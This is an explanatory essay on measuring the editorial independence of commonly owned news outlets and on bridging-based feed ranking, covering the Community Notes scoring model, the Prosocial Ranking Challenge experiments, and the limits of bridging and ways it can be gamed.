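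Overlap alone is a poor sign of an owner's control, because unrelated outlets also cover the same big events and use the same agency reports. Carragher and Carley therefore use information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They try to predict whether an outlet covered an event from the number of sister outlets (those with the same owner) that covered it and the number of other outlets that did. They then separate the information that only sister outlets provide from the rest:

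editorial independence = 1 − (information only from sister outlets ÷ all the information).

The following invented figures, in bits, compare a site that mostly runs agency stories with one that mostly runs stories its head office has chosen.

| Information about the site's coverage | Agency stories | Head office's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Only from sister outlets | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| From either sister outlets or others | 0.06 | 0.01 |
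| Only from other outlets | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Only from combining the two | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Editorial independence | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Sister outlets provide 0.07 bits of information about each site, so the sites would score the same on a simple measure of overlap, but their scores on the new measure differ widely. A site that only covers what everyone else covers also scores high on the new measure, so an outlet that counts as independent by this measure may add nothing to the diversity of the news.

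In the real data, the event coverage of two sites with the same owner shared about 20 times as much information as chance would predict, and their front pages shared about 40 times as much. Carragher and Carley also followed 212 outlets after they were bought or merged. Within six months, 54% had a sustained drop in independence, compared with 26% of similar outlets whose ownership had not changed. When deals failed, the target's coverage did not move towards the would-be buyer's. Owners may still prefer to buy outlets that were already changing in the direction they wanted, and outlets may cover the same events only because they serve the same region.

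This measure would give regulators evidence they cannot get from the Diversity Index or a count of households. They could estimate a merger's effect on coverage before approving it and check the result afterwards. They could also see where ownership is a weak proxy. A separate comparison of television broadcasts from 2015 and 2016 found that stations' content overlapped with that of stations in the same national network, but hardly at all with that of stations under the same owner.

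Carragher and Carley suggest that regulators have blocked large deals rather than the most editorially harmful ones. Their evidence is thin because it rests on three independent regulatory decisions and on projections of what would have happened. In those projections, a typical blocked deal would have reduced independence across the news system more than a typical approved one, which supports the regulators' decisions, but the blocked deals would have been no worse per outlet bought. The 47 approved deals each did little damage, but together they lowered projected average independence by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a loss that regulators cannot see if they review each deal separately. The FCC's best-known intervention also looks sound by this measure. In 2018 the FCC stopped Sinclair from buying Tribune Media. It had not assessed editorial independence, but Sinclair's outlets were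 the least independent of those held by the 61 owners in the study.

The method measures what outlets publish, so it would miss changes in what platforms show people. Estimated monthly visits from search engines to the news sites fell from 2.8 billion in May 2024 to 1.6 billion in June 2026, after Google began putting AI-written summaries in its US search results. Average editorial independence and the differences between outlets' coverage stayed roughly constant over the whole study period.

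## Ranking for approval across political groups

Regulators have no agreed measure of pluralism to impose on a feed, but X and several research teams have built systems that optimise for something closer to a social goal than engagement. Many use bridging-based ranking, which favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree, or that are likely to improve relations between them. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the aim as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue or cooperate productively. By contrast, ranking by stated preference on Twitter mostly showed people fewer posts by their opponents.

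### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or unhelpful. Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, the programme recommended any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit.

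Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the baseline tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for rater leniency and shared viewpoint. Twitter showed a note to all users if iₙ was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if iₙ was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

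The system estimates all the terms from past ratings, without data on which party a rater supports. It minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the baseline, leniency and note terms (0.15) as for the viewpoints (0.03). As much approval as possible is therefore attributed to viewpoint, and a note gets a high iₙ only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

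In an invented example, the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and raters on the left have a viewpoint of +1 and those on the right −1. The table shows the terms that minimise the error for two notes, with the penalty counted once per rating.

| | Partisan favourite | Cross-party note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 88 of 90 | 7 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
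| All helpful ratings | 89 of 100 | 14 of 20 |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.49 | 0 |
| Note's own term, iₙ | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Passes the old 84% rule | Yes | No |
| Passes the 0.40 threshold | No | Yes |

Both sides rate the cross-party note alike, so its viewpoint is zero. Its average rating of 0.70 is 0.50 above the baseline, and the penalty shrinks this to 0.50/1.15 = 0.43. For the partisan favourite, the model predicts a rating of about 0.95 from the left and just below zero from the right, close to the actual ratings. Another 900 helpful ratings from the left would lower its own term to 0.17, because viewpoint would then explain almost all of its support. To pass the threshold, it would need helpful ratings from six of the ten raters on the right instead of one.

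Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Twitter, whose surveys suggest that the new method chose better notes. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the new method's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than those of the simpler methods, and Democrats about three points. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction in agreement was 26%. In live tests, notes reduced likes and retweets of the posts they appeared on by 25% to 34%, so Twitter expanded a feature that lowered engagement with those posts.

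Two parts of the design limit which disagreements count. The model represents each viewpoint with a single number, because a second barely improved its predictions. Agreement between urban and rural raters, or between ethnic groups, therefore counts only to the extent that those divides match the main one. The system also ignores raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the labels that notes later received. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removed about half of all raters. Twitter wanted to keep out careless users, but the rule can also exclude people who often reject what the two main camps agree on.

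### How many notes X shows

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. X showed only 10.0% of them to the public and withdrew 30.2% of those after further ratings, so about 7% stayed up. The cross-party note in the invented example would also disappear if a single rater changed their vote to "unhelpful", because its own term would fall to 0.39.

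The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million Community Notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that X had left more than 90% of them unpublished, as *'Stuck in limbo'* (2025) reports. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024.

In late 2025, X began letting AI accounts write notes, while volunteers still did the rating. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compares AI-written and human-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

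| | Notes by people | Notes by AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown, all subjects | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Share shown, politics | 5.7% | 15.8% |

Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral in tone. Careful wording may therefore help some political corrections win approval from opponents, though the AI accounts may also have chosen posts that were easier to correct.

Disagreement is only one reason for the low figures. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, and small language communities have few raters. *Community Notes* (2025) found that of 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no note rated helpful. But X also holds back notes with plenty of ratings if their support comes mostly from one side, even when a majority of raters approve.

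In June 2026, posts about the Los Angeles mayoral primary falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had added his votes a minute after those of other candidates. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) counts 60 notes on 29 such posts, which had about 25 million views. Of these notes, 51 correctly explained the error, and X showed none of them. Nearly all had enough ratings but no consensus. Agents of Influence concludes that disagreement along party lines can block the correction of a basic fact.

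That October, the watchdog NewsGuard checked 189 posts containing false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Other platforms are nevertheless copying the method. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta has begun tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers there. Meta's Oversight Board does not consider the method an adequate replacement.

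One political group's veto does less damage when a platform uses cross-group approval to rank posts than when it uses that approval to check facts, because a post that fails the test is only ranked lower. Columbia Journalism Review criticises Community Notes for failing on divisive subjects, but accepts that promoting posts liked by people with different opinions could help reduce polarization.

### Moving hostile posts down

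The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments changed the order and sources of posts with no detectable effect on affective polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostile content directly. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, such as partisan animosity and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four.

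After a week with flagged posts moved far down the feed, participants rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, adding flagged posts made ratings 2.48 degrees colder. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly. The first estimate is considerably uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

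### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last and whether they occur on other platforms. They recruited desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X in the United States and analysed data from 9,386 of them. From September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election, a browser extension sent the first few dozen items in each person's feed to the researchers' server. The server returned the items unchanged for a control group and applied one of five ranking systems for everyone else. Expert judges had chosen three of these systems in an open competition. The organisers added two based on software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped pay for them.

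One of the Jigsaw-based systems, "Uprank Bridging", reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted points for hostile content:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity.

"Bridging" is the same average of six scores. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that treats people as outsiders. "Toxicity" covers insults, threats, attacks on people's identity and a general toxicity score. Neither system added or removed anything.

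"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed. Many of the new posts contradicted common beliefs about Democrats or Republicans, such as a post by a conservative who supports abortion rights. Others came from sources the user tended to agree with but took a position the user did not share, or the reverse. A language model filtered out posts that were strongly partisan, conspiratorial or written to provoke outrage.

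"Diverse Approval" was the most similar to Community Notes. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model predicted an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The model predicted each group's opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, and a post qualified if both scores were at least 3. No Republicans or Democrats rated the posts, and the team did not systematically check the predictions against real people's opinions. From mid-November, the system stopped adding posts about city and state politics.

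"Add News" inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating companies considered reliable, and these could make up to 15% of the feed. A quarter of the posts it drew on came from outlets on the left, half from moderate ones and a quarter from the right. The system then chose posts on subjects similar to those the user had already been shown. It did not try to keep the political balance, so an individual user's selection might not have been balanced.

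### What changed

The table gives changes relative to the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes of active use per day. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | User experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
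| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | −0.20† | +0.32† |

The polarization measure combines ratings of each party with answers about having friends in it. On ratings alone, people had favoured their own party by about 40 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and the rankers reduced that gap by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that this would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization. The 1.5-degree reduction is less certain than the result for the combined measure and is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

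About half of the overall change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which reduces affective polarization without improving their opinion of the other party. The result is therefore hard to compare with that of Piccardi and colleagues, who measured only warmth towards the other party.

Ranking by predicted approval from both parties had no significant effect on polarization, while adding news and combining bridging with less toxicity did. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the effects of the five rankers, all of which are in the same direction, so these results do not establish that those two work better.

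Trust in other people rose slightly, but support for political violence, empathy with the other party, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Even the people who received extra news did no better on questions about recent headlines.

Reported experience on the platforms got slightly worse, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarization. The survey asked whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experience may have worsened because the team had too little chance to test the rankers on users, or because news about the other party is unpleasant to read even if it reduces hostility.

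### Engagement and the limits of the sample

The paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Overall, active time rose by about 11% on X but fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit. For comparison, YouTube's engineers reported a gain of 0.24% as a success. Facebook's owner would not benefit from extra time on X, so these results give it little reason to adopt the rankers on Facebook.

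The claim is easier to defend for all three platforms combined. The registered plan in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) defined the main measure of active time as the total across platforms. That total fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level.

The overall figures for time may also depend mostly on the two Jigsaw-based rankers. They are almost identical to the combined figures for those two, whereas a simple average of all five rankers would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook and only +0.13 on X. A likely reason is that the analysis compared people whose treatment started on the same date. The researchers set the control group's start date to match the earliest rankers, and the Jigsaw-based rankers started about a month before the others. Diverse Approval, which used the most direct form of bridging, reduced time on X by about 17%.

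These figures cover only desktop computers. The extension could not change or record what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Some of the drop in time spent on Facebook may be time that people moved to the mobile app. People who used the app saw the normal feed there, so they had less exposure to the new one.

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the researchers excluded nearly half of them, mostly for removing it within a week. Everyone kept their usual feed for at least the first two weeks, so these people left before the rankers could affect them, and their absence should not bias the comparison between groups. However, the results apply only to people willing to keep such software. The final survey had 3,739 responses, and there was no sign that the rankers affected whether people answered surveys. Among participants who had not used X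 before the experiment, the fall in polarization was smaller and not statistically significant.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts a larger effect if a platform changes everyone's feed, because the change would reach phones, people who become less hostile would share less hostile material, and journalists and politicians would adapt what they publish. The last reason is plausible, since European parties reportedly became more negative after Facebook's 2018 update. But this would increase the effect only if journalists and politicians responded to a bridging score by writing more constructively, and they might also find easier ways to raise the score.

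### Calm and agreement as proxies

Lower hostility and approval by both parties are also proxies, and each can work against pluralism. In a hypothetical example, a tenant posts an angry account of her eviction, and a landlords' association politely explains why it supports the law that allowed the eviction. The scores below use the formulas of the two Jigsaw-based rankers.

| Post | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Uprank Bridging | With toxicity downranked |
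|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Landlords' association | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

When the system ranks posts only by bridging, the tenant's post comes first because it tells a personal story. When the system also deducts points for moral outrage and insults, the association's post comes first, although nobody has judged which post is right. An editor who follows the critical model of democracy would put the tenant's post first. The version with the deductions is also the one that had a significant effect on polarization.

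Ranking posts by approval across parties can exclude views that are unpopular in every party. Suppose a tenth of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans want to close a naval base that both parties support. A filter based on the average member of each party will probably reject most posts calling for closure, while posts in favour of the base will pass. The feed may then look harmonious because one position is missing. In response to a similar worry, Ovadya and Thorburn argue that people can approve of a post without agreeing with it. A fair and well-argued case for closing the base might therefore pass, but supporters of closure would have to meet a standard of politeness that defenders of the base could ignore.

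Two groups can also agree on something harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. A post expressing that prejudice could score well on cross-party approval. They also cite critics who think destructive conflict can drive social change, so a system designed to reduce it may protect existing arrangements.

Stray and colleagues answer that they want "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. Ovadya and Thorburn take the same position and add that people should compare the risks of bridging with those of the present system, in which ranking by engagement already rewards some kinds of conflict.

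The comparison with existing feeds is fair, but the experiment cannot show that conflict became more constructive. If a ranker moves the tenant's post out of sight and readers feel warmer towards landlords, affective polarization falls just as it would after a useful argument. Telling these outcomes apart would require knowing which positions people saw and whether they came to understand those positions better. The team collected 196 million items from participants' feeds but had not analysed their text when it announced the results, so its findings do not show whether any ranker widened or narrowed the range of viewpoints.

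### Gaming a bridging score

Ovadya and Thorburn ask how the different versions of Goodhart's law might affect bridging metrics, and which metrics would best resist manipulation. They leave both questions open, but note that a platform could easily raise cross-party approval without affecting political debate by promoting puppy videos, which almost everyone likes. Diverse Approval avoided this problem by accepting only posts about political or social issues, though a politician's post saying that veterans deserve respect could still qualify.

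They also expect people to use fake accounts. Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group on the left could create accounts that rate notes as conservatives do, then use them to support its own note. In the earlier example, the partisan favourite had an own term of 0.26. Six such accounts with a viewpoint of −1 would raise it to 0.40, enough for X to show the note. The test of past ratings would exclude some of them, but accounts whose ratings usually matched the eventual consensus would pass.

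Blocking a note can take even less effort. Replacing one helpful vote with a hostile one was enough to remove the cross-party note, which had only 20 ratings. If a platform ranked news in the same way, a party could tell its supporters to reject every article by a newspaper that investigates it. The newspaper would lose its cross-party approval, and therefore much of its audience, even though its reporting had not changed.
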